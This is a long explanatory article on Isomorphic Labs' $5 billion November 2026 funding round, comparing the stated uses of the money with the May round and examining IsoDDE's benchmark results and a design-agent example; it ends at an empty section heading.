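# What Isomorphic Labs plans to do with its $5 billion Series C

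## What is Isomorphic Labs, and what did it raise in November 2026?

Isomorphic Labs is a London company that uses artificial intelligence to design new medicines. Its chief executive is Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and set up Isomorphic in 2021 inside Alphabet, Google's parent company. On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic announced a $5 billion funding round, six months after a round of $2.1 billion. At the time, it had no drug on the market and had not yet tested one in people. It intends to spend the money on its AI models, research into the biology of disease, infrastructure, and getting its first drugs into human trials.

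### A company built on AlphaFold

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does in the body and which other molecules can attach to it. Working out one shape in the laboratory could take years. DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence alone, and in 2020 scientists recognized it as a solution to this 50-year-old problem. In *Demis Hassabis on Isomorphic's $600 million raise, AI, and healthcare's future* (Garfinkle, 2025), Hassabis says he knew his team was "ready to take on something like protein-folding" when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. He and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

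Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so predicting protein shapes had an obvious use in medicine. Hassabis introduced the company in a post dated 1 November 2021, saying it aimed to rethink drug discovery "from first principles" (Isomorphic Labs, 2021). Three days later, Kahn (2021) reported that Hassabis would lead the for-profit company "in its initial phase" while remaining head of DeepMind. When Isomorphic Labs announced its first managers, it still called him the acting chief executive.

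He ended up running both companies for almost five years, until August 2026, when he handed over daily management of the laboratory, by then Google DeepMind, to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. One of his reasons was "leaning into my work at Isomorphic to help cure disease", according to a post in eNCA's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026).

Max Jaderberg runs Isomorphic's day-to-day operations. He became president on 1 January 2026, replacing Colin Murdoch, who became an adviser (Isomorphic Labs, 2025). Jaderberg joined when the company was founded and, as chief AI officer, led the development of its drug-design models. Before that he ran a research team at DeepMind, where his projects included AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Neither he nor Hassabis comes from the pharmaceutical industry, and the company relies on experienced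 drug designers who work alongside its machine-learning researchers. In November 2025 it had more than 300 employees across its London headquarters, an office in Lausanne, Switzerland, and a newer one in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

Isomorphic kept working with DeepMind after the spin-out, and in May 2024 they released AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and the kinds of molecules used as drugs. Isomorphic has since built a proprietary set of models called the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE. It predicts where a molecule will sit on a protein and estimates how tightly it will bind (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026).

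Isomorphic uses these models in both internal and partnered programs, each of which is an effort to find and develop a drug, usually against one molecule in the body. It wholly owns the internal programs, which concentrate on cancer and disorders of the immune system. It runs the partnered programs with the drugmakers Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson. Hassabis told Garfinkle that the company wanted to start with diseases where the chemistry is hard but scientists already understand how the disease works. Alzheimer's disease has too many unknowns to be a first choice. By November 2026 he was counting more than 20 programs, according to Dina (2026), in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*. Some of these may be a long way from having a drug to test.

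### The path from target to approved drug

A drug program starts with a target, the molecule that the drug should act on. Imatinib, a leukemia drug, blocks an abnormal enzyme that drives white blood cells to multiply. Adalimumab, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis, blocks a signaling protein that promotes inflammation. Researchers may choose the wrong target. If blocking a protein does not change the course of the disease, even a molecule that fits it perfectly will not help the patient.

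Researchers also have to choose a modality, the kind of molecule the drug will be. Imatinib is a small molecule, which chemists synthesize and patients swallow as a pill. Adalimumab is an antibody, a type of biologic. It is a far larger molecule that manufacturers produce in living cells and patients take by injection. Small molecules and biologics pose different design problems and need different factories.

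Chemists next look for compounds that attach to the target, then alter those compounds repeatedly to improve them. They want a high binding affinity, meaning that the molecule holds tightly to its target, but many molecules that bind tightly make useless drugs. They may also attach to other proteins and cause side effects, fail to dissolve, or break down in the liver before they can work. A team can make and test thousands of compounds before it picks a candidate, the molecule it will develop towards human testing. Isomorphic uses its models mostly at this stage, to predict test results so that chemists don't have to make and measure every compound.

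The candidate next goes through preclinical testing in cells and animals. Toxicologists give rising doses to animals, normally a rodent and one other species, to find out which organs the drug harms and at what dose. Other staff work out how to manufacture it at a consistent purity. Translational development, which links laboratory findings to human trials, happens at the same time. It includes deciding which patients to enroll, what dose to start with, and which measurable sign, such as a substance in the blood, would show that the drug is having its intended effect.

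Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must have an Investigational New Drug application (IND) in effect with the Food and Drug Administration. The application contains the animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan, and the trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Britain and the European Union have equivalent authorizations, so a London company could run its first trial in Europe without an IND.

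Human trials come in three phases:

- **Phase 1** tests mainly safety and dose, typically in 20 to 100 people. They are often healthy volunteers, though cancer drugs usually go straight to patients because many are too toxic to give to anyone else.
- **Phase 2** looks for signs of benefit in patients with the disease, up to a few hundred of them, and refines the dose.
- **Phase 3** tests whether the benefit holds up in large groups, often hundreds or thousands of patients, usually against a placebo or the existing treatment.

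If the results are good enough, the company applies for approval to sell the drug, and the regulator reviews the whole record, from animal data to manufacturing. Getting from target to approval commonly takes more than ten years, and most candidates that enter phase 1 are never approved.

On 2 November 2026, two weeks before the funding announcement, Jaderberg told a conference in London that Isomorphic's drug work was still preclinical and that it was in its "first innings" (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*). Even the company's most advanced program therefore has all three phases of clinical trials ahead of it.

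### Three funding rounds

On 31 March 2025, Isomorphic announced its first funding round to include investors from outside Alphabet, which raised $600 million (Isomorphic Labs, 2025). The round was led by Thrive Capital, a New York venture firm that had also invested in Google's rival OpenAI (Bloomberg, *Alphabet's AI Drug Unit Raises $600 Million From OpenAI Backer*, 2025). GV, Alphabet's venture-capital arm, took part, and Alphabet added to its existing investment.

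The second round, of $2.1 billion, followed on 12 May 2026. The company called it a Series B, since private companies letter their rounds of share sales to investors in order. Thrive led again, and Isomorphic Labs (2026) listed Alphabet and GV as returning backers. The new investors were MGX of Abu Dhabi and Temasek of Singapore, both state-backed; CapitalG, Alphabet's fund for larger and later investments; and the British government's UK Sovereign AI Fund.

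Two Californian venture firms, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, took over as joint leaders for the $5 billion Series C in November (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Andreessen Horowitz and "several other new investors" joined them, and every earlier backer invested again. The company described the round as oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more money than it was raising.

The three rounds come to $7.7 billion, of which $7.1 billion arrived in 2026. Some of the money came from within Isomorphic's own corporate group, through Alphabet, GV and CapitalG, but the amount is not public. 董's *估值至少达400亿美元！Alphabet旗下AI 药物研发公司Isomorphic Labs正就融资进行谈判*, a Chinese-language account of Bloomberg's reporting from October, says that Alphabet supplied a large part of the Series B and that Hassabis declined to give the size of its stake. For the Series C, the company mentioned only "continued significant investment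 from Alphabet". New investors clearly wanted shares, but the totals alone do not show how far Isomorphic has moved from dependence on its parent.

The company also did not disclose its valuation. The best available figure comes from Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the talks. In October it reported early discussions at $40 billion or more, possibly as much as $50 billion. On 4 November it put the figure at about $50 billion but warned that the details could still change. If the final terms matched, the $5 billion bought roughly a tenth of the company. Because Isomorphic has no drug in trials, the valuation reflects what investors expect of its technology and doesn't measure how well its drugs work.

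The round closed during a sell-off in technology shares. In *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, Jensen (2026) linked the sell-off to the downfall of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to voters' anger over data centers. Even so, Isomorphic's two rounds were the largest cash infusions in biotechnology that year.

### What a private funding announcement leaves out

A company that offers shares to the public in the United States must publish a prospectus listing the main purposes of the money and the approximate amount for each, or say there that it has no specific plan. It must also provide audited accounts and describe the risks, and investors can sue over material errors.

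Because Isomorphic sold its shares privately, it had no duty to show anyone else the budgets and laboratory data that its new investors could request before investing. It gave the public a press release of about two pages, much of it quotations from its own executives and two of the investors. The release lists purposes for the money but gives no amounts or timetable for spending. It also doesn't specify whether the whole $5 billion arrived at once or will come in installments, which are common in biotechnology.

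Isomorphic Labs reported "positive preclinical results" in its own programs and with partners, but MoveTheNeedle.news noted that it did not disclose the supporting data, which candidate it would test first, or when the first person might receive a dose. The amount raised, the date and the investors' names are solid facts, since the investors could contradict them if they were wrong. The claim about laboratory results deserves less weight because nobody outside the company can inspect them.

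Hassabis gave some of the missing details in interviews, including the number of programs and the kinds of drug he wants to make. His remarks are useful evidence of his intentions, but he can revise them more easily than a written commitment. Any split of the $5 billion between computing, staff and trials is an outsider's estimate until the company publishes figures. Some figures will eventually become public, because British law requires private companies to file annual accounts within nine months of their year-end. Accounts for a year ending in December 2026 would not be due until the end of September 2027, and they would include only the first few weeks after the round.

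## What did the company say the money is for, and how does that differ from May?

Until those accounts appear, the fullest public statement of what the $5 billion is for is one paragraph in the November release. In it, Isomorphic Labs gave five uses:

- maturing IsoDDE, its drug-design engine
- extending its AI models into new areas of biology
- creating a network of partners to study how diseases work
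- building global infrastructure for "AI-led bioengineering"
- continuing to build the organization it needs to take drugs through human trials.

In May, Isomorphic Labs said it would use its $2.1 billion Series B to develop and deploy IsoDDE, move more drug programs towards the clinic, and meet its existing hiring targets. In November, the company kept the first two aims, added research into disease and two kinds of infrastructure, and left out hiring. It was still advertising jobs that month, so the omission is weak evidence that it had stopped hiring.

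### The five uses in November

Work on the engine is the oldest of the five. Isomorphic was already raising money for a "next-generation AI drug design engine" in March 2025, and in November 2026 it said it would "continue to mature IsoDDE". It did not specify whether that means making the engine's predictions more accurate, covering more kinds of molecule, or making the models easier for chemists to use.

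The company also plans to "expand deeper into new biology with highly advanced models". In his own statement, Hassabis called them "foundational biology models". Such a model would presumably have to go beyond IsoDDE's predictions about binding and predict what a drug does in a cell or a patient after it attaches to its target. That is a harder problem, and the release doesn't describe such a model or the data it would be trained on.

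Isomorphic intends the "partner ecosystem" to improve understanding of "mechanistic disease biology", the chain of events in the body that leads to an illness. Researchers understood that chain in the leukemia that imatinib treats, but for many other diseases nobody knows it well enough to pick a target with confidence. Isomorphic said it wanted this knowledge to deliver "new and transformative classes of therapeutics". It did not say who the partners would be. They could include drugmakers, hospitals, universities and companies that hold patient data, and each would want something different in return.

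The vaguest item is "the global infrastructure required to power the future of AI-led bioengineering", which could mean data centers, automated laboratories, new offices or large collections of biological data. Bioengineering is also broader than drug design, since it normally includes engineering cells and tissues, but the only products the company mentioned were medicines. Jaderberg referred to "the infrastructure we are establishing for the future of bioengineering", which is no more specific. The company evidently considers the item important, because the release mentions it in the subheading.

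The last use is "scalable AI-first translational and clinical development infrastructure". This means the staff, software and procedures needed to choose patients and doses, run trials and report the results to regulators. "AI-first" probably means that Isomorphic intends to design those procedures around AI from the start, whereas an older drugmaker would add AI to its existing ones. The company said it would build the infrastructure "as it advances its drug candidates to clinical trials". It did not separately mention the direct costs it will have to pay for any trial it runs itself, such as manufacturing the doses and paying the hospitals that treat the patients.

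The company listed five plans for the money in the body of the release, but the subheading grouped its plans into three: its simulation models, its pipeline of drug candidates and its bioengineering infrastructure. The trade press article *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (pharmaphorum, 2026) reported the shorter list, so its summary of how Isomorphic would use the money didn't mention a partner network or clinical infrastructure. It did include the pipeline, which has no sentence to itself in the longer list.

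Isomorphic presented nearly all of this as work in progress. It will "continue" to mature the engine, "is creating" the partner network, and "is building" the bioengineering infrastructure, and the money will support the "continued build" of its clinical organization. The status of the biology models is less clear, because "expand deeper" into new biology implies that the company has already started, but it used the future tense.

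These phrases don't show when the work started. "Is creating" could describe a network with ten members or a few early conversations. *Head of Clinical Sciences*, an Isomorphic Labs job advertisement for Cambridge, Massachusetts, was online by April 2026, a month before the Series B. The company was therefore recruiting people to lead its clinical work well before it listed clinical infrastructure as a use of investors' money. By the company's account, the Series C will mainly let it do more of its existing work, and do it faster.

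### What Hassabis added in an interview

Hassabis also discussed the money in remarks Bloomberg published on the day of the announcement. According to Dina, he said the round would speed up the company's move towards clinical trials. He also said Isomorphic would use it to go beyond small molecules into "pretty much all modalities", including biologics such as antibodies.

The remark about trials adds little to the release, in which Hassabis had already mentioned "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials". The remark about modalities goes further, because Isomorphic did not list a move into new kinds of drug among the uses of the money in the release. It said there only that its models already work across multiple modalities, and called its pipeline "multi-modality".

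A pipeline that already contains several kinds of drug is somewhat at odds with a plan to move beyond small molecules. The two descriptions could both be accurate if most of the programs are still small molecules and the biologics are few or at an early stage, but the company has not published a breakdown. The mix affects how it spends the money, since biologics need their own factories. Anyone who expects a large investment in biologics is relying on what Hassabis told a reporter.

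He also told Bloomberg he wanted a platform that could produce "hundreds of drugs a year". The release has no target for the number of drugs.

### The shorter list in May

The May release was mostly about scale. Isomorphic Labs said the Series B would speed up its "evolution from pioneering novel AI models to applying them at scale". The money was mainly for the "continued development and deployment" of IsoDDE, where deployment means using the engine in real drug programs. The company expected to start more programs as a result and to move all of them "towards the clinic" sooner.

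The money would also support "existing hiring targets" for AI, engineering, drug design and clinical staff across the company's sites. The word "existing" suggests that Isomorphic had set those targets before the round. It did not publish them, so outsiders cannot check whether it has met them. The subheading also included the aim to "scale its business globally", but the only explanation in the text was this hiring at several sites.

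Ruth Porat, president and chief investment officer of Google and Isomorphic's parent company, Alphabet, said the funding would help "bring important interventions to market with greater speed". Isomorphic's own list of uses went only as far as clinical trials. In November, the company quoted nobody from Alphabet and again mentioned no stage of development beyond clinical trials.

May's list was close to the one for the $600 million round of March 2025, when Isomorphic Labs said it would develop its engine, advance its own programs into clinical development and expand its team. The company first added a partner network and infrastructure to its plans for the money in November.

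### May and November compared

The table compares the two 2026 releases. "New" means that Isomorphic listed the item as a use of the money in November but not in May. The work itself may have begun before November.

| Item | May 2026 (Series B) | November 2026 (Series C) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | "Continued development and deployment" of IsoDDE | "Continue to mature IsoDDE" | Carried over |
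| Biology models | Not a separate use, though the company said IsoDDE could help it "navigate novel biological systems" | "Expand deeper into new biology with highly advanced models" | New |
| Pipeline | Speed up and expand programs "towards the clinic" | "Progress and scale" internal and partnered candidates, and advance them to trials | Carried over |
| Clinical infrastructure | Not a separate use, though the hiring targets included clinical staff | Continue to build "AI-first" translational and clinical development infrastructure | New |
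| Partners | Novartis, Lilly and Johnson & Johnson, as support for the company's approach | Create a "partner ecosystem" to study disease mechanisms, with no partner's name | New |
| Bioengineering infrastructure | No mention | Build global infrastructure for "AI-led bioengineering" | New |
| Computing | No mention of computing power | No mention of computing power | Absent from both |
| Hiring | Meet existing targets in AI, engineering, drug design and clinical work | No mention | No longer mentioned |
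| Dates | No date for a first trial | No date for a first trial | Absent from both |
| Sums | $2.1 billion, with no split | $5 billion, with no split | No split in either |

Among the new items, clinical infrastructure is new mainly as a phrase. Isomorphic wanted clinical staff in May, was already advertising for a head of clinical sciences, and itself called the work a "continued build". People are a large part of any clinical organization, so the infrastructure the company listed in November may include some of what it called hiring in May.

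The biology models are a clearer addition. In May, Isomorphic said its existing tool, IsoDDE, was accurate enough to help it explore unfamiliar biology. By November, it was asking investors to pay for further models.

The partner network is probably the biggest change. In May, the company presented drugmakers as customers and cited its deals with them as "a significant validation" of its approach. In November, Isomorphic wanted partners who could teach it about disease, and it listed the search for them among the things the new money would support. It therefore presumably expects to bear some of the cost, perhaps by paying for data or joint research. The release contains no terms, so it is unclear whether Isomorphic will pay its partners more than they pay it.

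Bioengineering infrastructure is hard to classify because it is unclear what it includes. If it is mainly computers, Isomorphic was almost certainly already paying for some of it in May as part of developing IsoDDE. If it includes the company's own automated laboratories, the change from May is larger.

### From a working engine to the biology of disease

The two releases also differ in emphasis. In May, Hassabis said the company had shown that its approach was "fundamentally sound" and that the focus now was "scaling our technology to its full potential". Jaderberg said more bluntly, "Our drug design engine works." The message to investors was that Isomorphic had finished the uncertain part of its work and needed money to expand what it was already doing.

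In November, Hassabis listed "building foundational biology models, deepening our systemic disease understanding" and moving the first programs towards trials. All of these are quite uncertain, because models of biology are research and most drug candidates fail in human trials.

One explanation is that the company's main problem has changed. If IsoDDE can design a good molecule for most targets, the harder problem is choosing which targets are worth a drug, and better molecular design won't help with that choice. Hassabis said in 2025 that Isomorphic would begin with diseases that scientists already understood. That was a sensible way to avoid the problem, but it limits how many diseases the company can treat. With $5 billion, Isomorphic can afford to start on some that are less well understood. This explanation is an inference from the list of uses, and neither Hassabis nor Jaderberg gave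 this reason in the release.

A more ordinary explanation is that Isomorphic described a bigger project to justify raising more money. It was raising more than twice as much as it had six months earlier, with new investors leading the round. Repeating that the engine worked and needed scaling would have been a weak case for so much extra money. Both explanations could be true, and the wording doesn't show how much each contributed.

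Isomorphic remained confident in its engine and added the new plans without withdrawing any earlier claims. In May, Jaderberg had used the phrase "unprecedented speed" to describe the search for candidates. In early November, Dina quoted him as saying, "Our hypothesis has been proven." In the release two weeks later, Hassabis claimed "unprecedented precision and speed" for the engine.

Isomorphic claimed more progress in November than in May. In May, Jaderberg said the engine was "identifying viable candidates". In November, the company reported "positive preclinical results", which it said were "setting the stage for clinical entry". Outsiders can learn more from this claim than from the change from "scaling" to "deepening", because later data could contradict it.

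### How much the wording can show

Most of the evidence in Isomorphic's other publications is against treating every difference between the releases as a change of plan.

On the day of the announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) also posted a short notice on its website with a link to the full release. In the notice, the company said it was scaling IsoDDE and its pipeline of candidates, but it left out biology models, the partner network and both kinds of infrastructure. It obviously had not abandoned them that same day, and left them out because the notice was shorter than the release.

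Hiring matters most because it is the only use on May's list that disappeared completely. Isomorphic Labs' *Research Leader / Senior Research Investigator (Computational Drug Design), London* was online by 12 November, five days before the release. The company wanted computational chemists to choose targets, find the first compounds that act on them, and improve promising compounds until one is good enough to be a candidate. Isomorphic Labs' *Research Leader / Senior Scientist (Computational Drug Design), Cambridge, MA*, for similar jobs at the American office, was online by 8 October. A company can leave an advertisement up after filling a post, so these pages don't show how many people Isomorphic hired, but they make it very unlikely that it had stopped recruiting. Perhaps the Series B had already covered its hiring goals, or Isomorphic regarded new staff as part of the infrastructure.

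The November release also dropped the company's slogan. In May, both Hassabis and Joshua Kushner, the chief executive of Thrive Capital, spoke of a mission "to solve all disease". Isomorphic does not seem to have become more modest as its first trials approached, since the London advertisement still contained "an ambition to solve all disease" and the slogan was the headline of the company's homepage in July.

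Similarly, Isomorphic named three drugmakers in May but none in November, when it wrote only of results "with partners". But it was plainly still interested in working with large drugmakers. Two days after the round, it announced a research collaboration with the American drugmaker MSD (Merck & Co. in the US), according to TrustList's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5 billion Series C*.

Computing power is the best evidence that the company's official list of uses for the Series B money was incomplete. The May release did not mention it, but in an interview published fifteen days later, chief executive Demis Hassabis said that "near-term, the obvious thing is more compute" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Demis Hassabis on his rush to ‘solve all disease’*).

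A release can also mislead readers about how soon a plan will happen. In the heading of its March 2025 release, Isomorphic promised to "advance therapeutic programs into the clinic". Almost 20 months later, it had not yet given a drug to a person. It may well have spent some of the $600 million on bringing those programs closer to a trial, as it said it would.

The prepositions are an even less reliable sign of change, because whoever drafted these texts probably did not choose them as signals. The programs were going "into the clinic" in March 2025 and "towards the clinic" in May 2026, which could look like a retreat. In November, Isomorphic wrote of advancing its candidates "to clinical trials", but Hassabis said "towards clinical trials" in the same release.

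The November release is fairly good evidence that Isomorphic means to spend money on the items it added, a partner network and clinical infrastructure, because the company publicly committed to them and journalists and investors can now ask what became of them. It is very weak evidence that the company has stopped spending on anything else, since the drafters may have dropped an item to shorten the paragraph or because they thought it was old news.

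Unless the investors attached undisclosed conditions, Isomorphic can also use what remains of the $2.1 billion for clinical infrastructure and pay computational chemists out of the $5 billion. The two lists of planned uses are therefore best read as descriptions of the same growing budget, written six months apart.

### What both releases leave out

The largest omission from the November release is how Isomorphic will divide the money. It could spend $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else, or the reverse, and either would fit the release's wording. The first split would make it a research laboratory with a few drugs, while the second could pay for many human trials. The order of the release's list doesn't indicate the amounts. Clinical development comes last, but human trials are the most expensive part of development for most drugs that reach the market.

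Computing power is missing from both lists, but it must be somewhere in the budget because large AI models can't be trained or run without it. It may fall under IsoDDE in May and under IsoDDE or bioengineering infrastructure in November. Manufacturing is missing too, and must also be in the budget, because Isomorphic will need its drugs made to the standard that regulators require for human use. It did not say in either release whether it would build a plant or pay a contractor. It also did not mention buying other companies, although that would be a quick way to acquire a clinical team or a drug already in trials.

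Neither release gives a date for a first trial, though Quartz (2026) reported in May that Isomorphic was aiming for the end of the year. By November, Hassabis would not give Bloomberg an updated target. Because the releases left the date out, the company had no written deadline to correct when the expected date moved.

Isomorphic also did not say, in May or in November, how long the money should last. Biotechnology companies often tell investors that a round will fund them for a certain number of years, or until they have the results of a particular trial. Outsiders can then estimate how fast the company expects to spend and when to check whether the plan has worked. Isomorphic did not publish how many people it wanted to hire, how many drug candidates it hoped to test or which disease it would tackle first.

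## What does it mean to scale IsoDDE and build new biology models?

Isomorphic has published detailed test results for IsoDDE but none for the "foundational biology models" that Hassabis mentioned in November, so its plan to improve IsoDDE is much easier to judge than its plan to model cells and patients.

### How IsoDDE designs a molecule

Suppose a team wants to block a protein that drives a disease. IsoDDE can predict the protein's three-dimensional structure with a drug molecule attached, using only the protein's amino acid sequence and the chemical structure of the small molecule, called a ligand. Predicting the two together helps because many proteins change shape to accommodate a ligand. A model that treated the protein as rigid could fit the ligand into the wrong shape.

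If the team doesn't have a ligand yet, IsoDDE can look for pockets, the hollows in a protein where a small molecule could lodge. It works from the protein's sequence alone and ranks the amino acids by how likely they are to touch a ligand. Some pockets are "cryptic", meaning they open only when a suitable molecule binds, as GEN's *Pharma Races to Scale AI as Billions Flow into Drug Discovery* explains. Chemists can't see these pockets in the protein's usual structure.

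Finding more pockets would give chemists more proteins to work on. In *How a Google DeepMind spin off hunts hidden drug targets*, Isomorphic's Adrian Stecuła said that many diseases already have known associated proteins, and that much of the hope for machine learning is that it will make more of those proteins "tractable".

Given a pocket and a ligand, IsoDDE estimates their binding affinity. Chemists need this mostly to rank compounds, so that from a list of 200 variants they can make only the ten best. The established computational method is free-energy perturbation (FEP), which simulates the movement of atoms while gradually turning one molecule into another, then calculates how the change affects binding. FEP is accurate but slow, and it normally requires a structure measured in a laboratory.

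IsoDDE also designs new molecules. Isomorphic Labs' *Our Tech* puts the number of possible drug-like molecules at around 10<sup>60</sup>. A computer checking a billion of them every second since the universe began would have checked fewer than 10<sup>27</sup>, so no search can be exhaustive. IsoDDE instead proposes promising molecules, predicts their properties, alters the molecules and predicts again. Scientists then decide which ones to make and test.

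During this loop the engine also has to check solubility and the other properties that rule out many tight binders. If the target is inside the cell, the molecule must also pass through the cell membrane. These aims often conflict. Adding a greasy chemical group may tighten the binding but make the molecule less soluble, and fixing the solubility may weaken the binding again.

In November, Isomorphic Labs said it was combining these models with "proprietary agents that navigate and reason over highly complex biological systems". An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and decides which tools to use. The release gave no example, but Jaderberg had discussed one use in 2025 on a podcast run by Sequoia Capital, which later co-led the Series C. According to Sequoia's *The Quest to ‘Solve All Diseases’ with AI*, he stressed the importance of agents that can learn to search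 the whole space of possible designs. Such an agent would run the design loop itself, and a chemist would only set the requirements.

The reference to "biological systems" suggests another job, such as weighing the evidence about a disease and proposing a target. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, which GEN describes as a group of agents built with Google's Gemini model, already does this and has proposed new targets and new uses for existing drugs. Isomorphic has not made clear whether its own agents do similar work or only design molecules.

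### The February 2026 tests

Most of the public evidence about IsoDDE comes from *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*, a 27-page technical report that Isomorphic Labs released on 10 February 2026. The table gives the report's main results, as listed in Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. Boltz-2 is an open-source model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and P2Rank is a widely used open-source program for finding pockets.

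| Task | Test | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of a protein with a small molecule | Runs N' Poses, cases least like the training data | 50% correct | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| Same task | FoldBench | 75.99% correct | AlphaFold 3: 64.90% |
| Structure of an antibody with its target | FoldBench | 75.58% correct | AlphaFold 3: 47.90% |
| Same task | 334 new complexes, high-quality predictions only | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
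| Binding affinity (correlation with measured values) | FEP+ 4 | 0.85 | Physics-based FEP+: 0.78 |
| Same task | OpenFE | 0.73 | Physics-based FEP+: 0.72 |
| Same task | CASP16 | 0.75 | Next best method: 0.65 |
| Finding pockets (1 is a perfect score) | Structures newer than the training data | 0.75 | P2Rank: 0.51 |
| Finding cryptic pockets | Subset of the same structures | 0.17 | P2Rank: 0.10 |

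The result in the first row attracted the most attention. Runs N' Poses contains 2,600 high-resolution structures of proteins with ligands attached, according to *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026). The benchmark records how closely each one resembles structures that could have been in a model's training data. Researchers usually count a prediction as correct only if the ligand's atoms lie, on average, within about two ångströms of their real positions, which is slightly more than the length of a typical chemical bond.

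The hardest group has similarity scores of 0 to 20 out of 100. A model that had only memorized familiar examples would do badly on it, and a company that works on new targets will often face such cases. One example from the group, reported by Isomorphic Labs (2026), is an inhibitor that sits in a cryptic pocket where two copies of the immune protein NKG2D meet. IsoDDE predicted the structure correctly, and AlphaFold 3 failed.

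The company's claim to have "more than doubled" AlphaFold 3's accuracy applies to this hardest group. On FoldBench, a separate test, the lead for small molecules was 11 percentage points. That is still a large improvement, but a chemist working on a familiar kind of protein would notice it less.

IsoDDE was wrong half the time in the hard group, so its users need a way to tell which predictions are right. One method is to run a model repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* compared 25 predicted poses for each of more than 2,300 protein-ligand pairs and found that agreement was a sign of accuracy. Isomorphic's chemists could presumably use the same check.

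The affinity scores are correlations, where 1 would mean that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the laboratory measurements. IsoDDE clearly beat the physics-based method on FEP+ 4, a small set of well-studied proteins, but the two were practically level on OpenFE. Matching the physics-based method is still useful to the company, because IsoDDE produced its results faster and without an experimental structure to start from. Its accuracy was also about the same for molecules with low, medium and high similarity to known ones.

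In CASP16, a blind contest in 2024, entrants had to predict affinities before the organizers revealed the answers. Isomorphic appears to have run IsoDDE on the same molecules afterwards, so the result is somewhat weaker evidence than a win in the contest would have been.

IsoDDE's results fall furthest short of the headline claims in pocket finding. Isomorphic Labs wrote that IsoDDE's performance approaches that of fragment soaking, an experiment in which researchers soak protein crystals in tiny molecules and see where the molecules stick. A score of 0.75 for pockets in general gives that claim some support, but the score for cryptic, or hidden, pockets was only 0.17. IsoDDE did better than P2Rank on cryptic pockets, but it evidently still misses many of them or raises many false alarms.

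The company's best example of a cryptic pocket is on cereblon, a protein that helps cells tag damaged proteins for destruction. For about 15 years, chemists knew of one main place to attach a drug to it, the pocket where thalidomide binds. In early 2026, a research group reported that it had experimentally found a second pocket, which is hidden until a ligand binds. IsoDDE located both sites from cereblon's amino acid sequence alone. When researchers then specified the ligands, it placed them with errors of 0.12 and 0.33 ångströms, according to Clinical Laboratory International.

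The new pocket was the harder half of that test. Scientists had published structures of lenalidomide, the drug in the classic pocket, years earlier, so IsoDDE could have learned that answer from public data. Stecuła stressed that nobody had disclosed the new pocket before. The result is impressive, but it is a single case that the company chose to present, and the benchmark score is a better guide to how often IsoDDE would succeed on other proteins.

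The report had no benchmarks for two steps in the design process, generating molecules and predicting drug-like properties such as solubility. It covered structures with small molecules, structures with antibodies, affinity and pockets, although Isomorphic said it was showing only "a subset" of what IsoDDE can do. Public tests of property prediction exist. In February, Inductive Bio came first in a blind challenge to predict the properties of unseen compounds from real drug programs, GEN reported.

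### The Target D example

Isomorphic offered some evidence on the missing steps in autumn 2026, in a post Jaderberg wrote for the company's fifth anniversary. One of its examples was a drug target he called only "Target D". The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 retold the example in detail, and in very excited language, in *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻* (2026).

A drug designer first specified the target and how the molecule should affect it, for instance by blocking or activating it. The designer also set requirements for selectivity (leaving other proteins alone), solubility and the ability to pass through cell membranes. The designer then gave this specification to a design agent, which searched for two to four days.

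At first the agent tried a wide range of unfamiliar chemical structures. It then concentrated on the regions of chemical space that looked promising and refined the designs it had found there. Programmers call this a shift from exploration to exploitation. An agent may end up with a mediocre family of molecules if it narrows its search too early, and it wastes time on bad ones if it narrows too late.

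Because the requirements conflicted, the agent looked for designs on the "Pareto frontier" rather than the one with the highest score. A design is on the frontier if no other design is better in one respect without being worse in another. If molecule A is more potent and more soluble than molecule B, there is no reason to make B, but if A is more potent and B is more soluble, both stay on the list and a chemist can choose between them.

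Jaderberg also compared the search with ordinary screening, in which a company tests a fixed collection of 100,000 to a billion compounds. On a map of possible molecules, the collection covered one small cluster, while the agent's designs spread across the areas that best matched the specification. IsoDDE itself predicted which areas matched, so the comparison mainly shows that the agent searched widely.

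The laboratory work is stronger evidence. Researchers tested the designed molecules alongside reference molecules from the literature, which human experts had taken three to five years to develop. They plotted concentration-response curves, which show how much a compound changes the target's activity as the dose rises. These curves are more informative than a binding measurement because a molecule can bind to a protein without affecting what the protein does.

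A concentration-response curve measures only the size of an effect and the dose needed to produce it, although 新智元 wrote that the AI's molecules did extremely well "in every dimension". The account doesn't specify whether solubility and membrane permeability were also measured in the laboratory or only predicted. It doesn't include potency figures, the number of molecules made, or any results from animals. It also doesn't identify the target, the disease or the molecules, so other chemists can't repeat the experiment.

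Comparing days with years is also not quite fair, because the two to four days cover only the computer search, while the three to five years include making and testing compounds in the laboratory. The earlier chemists also had to work out what kind of molecule affects the target, and IsoDDE may have learned from their published results. The article called the new molecules a starting point for further development, which would put them well short of a drug candidate. Finding a good starting point in less than a week would still save a drug company a great deal of work.

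### The dispute over undisclosed methods

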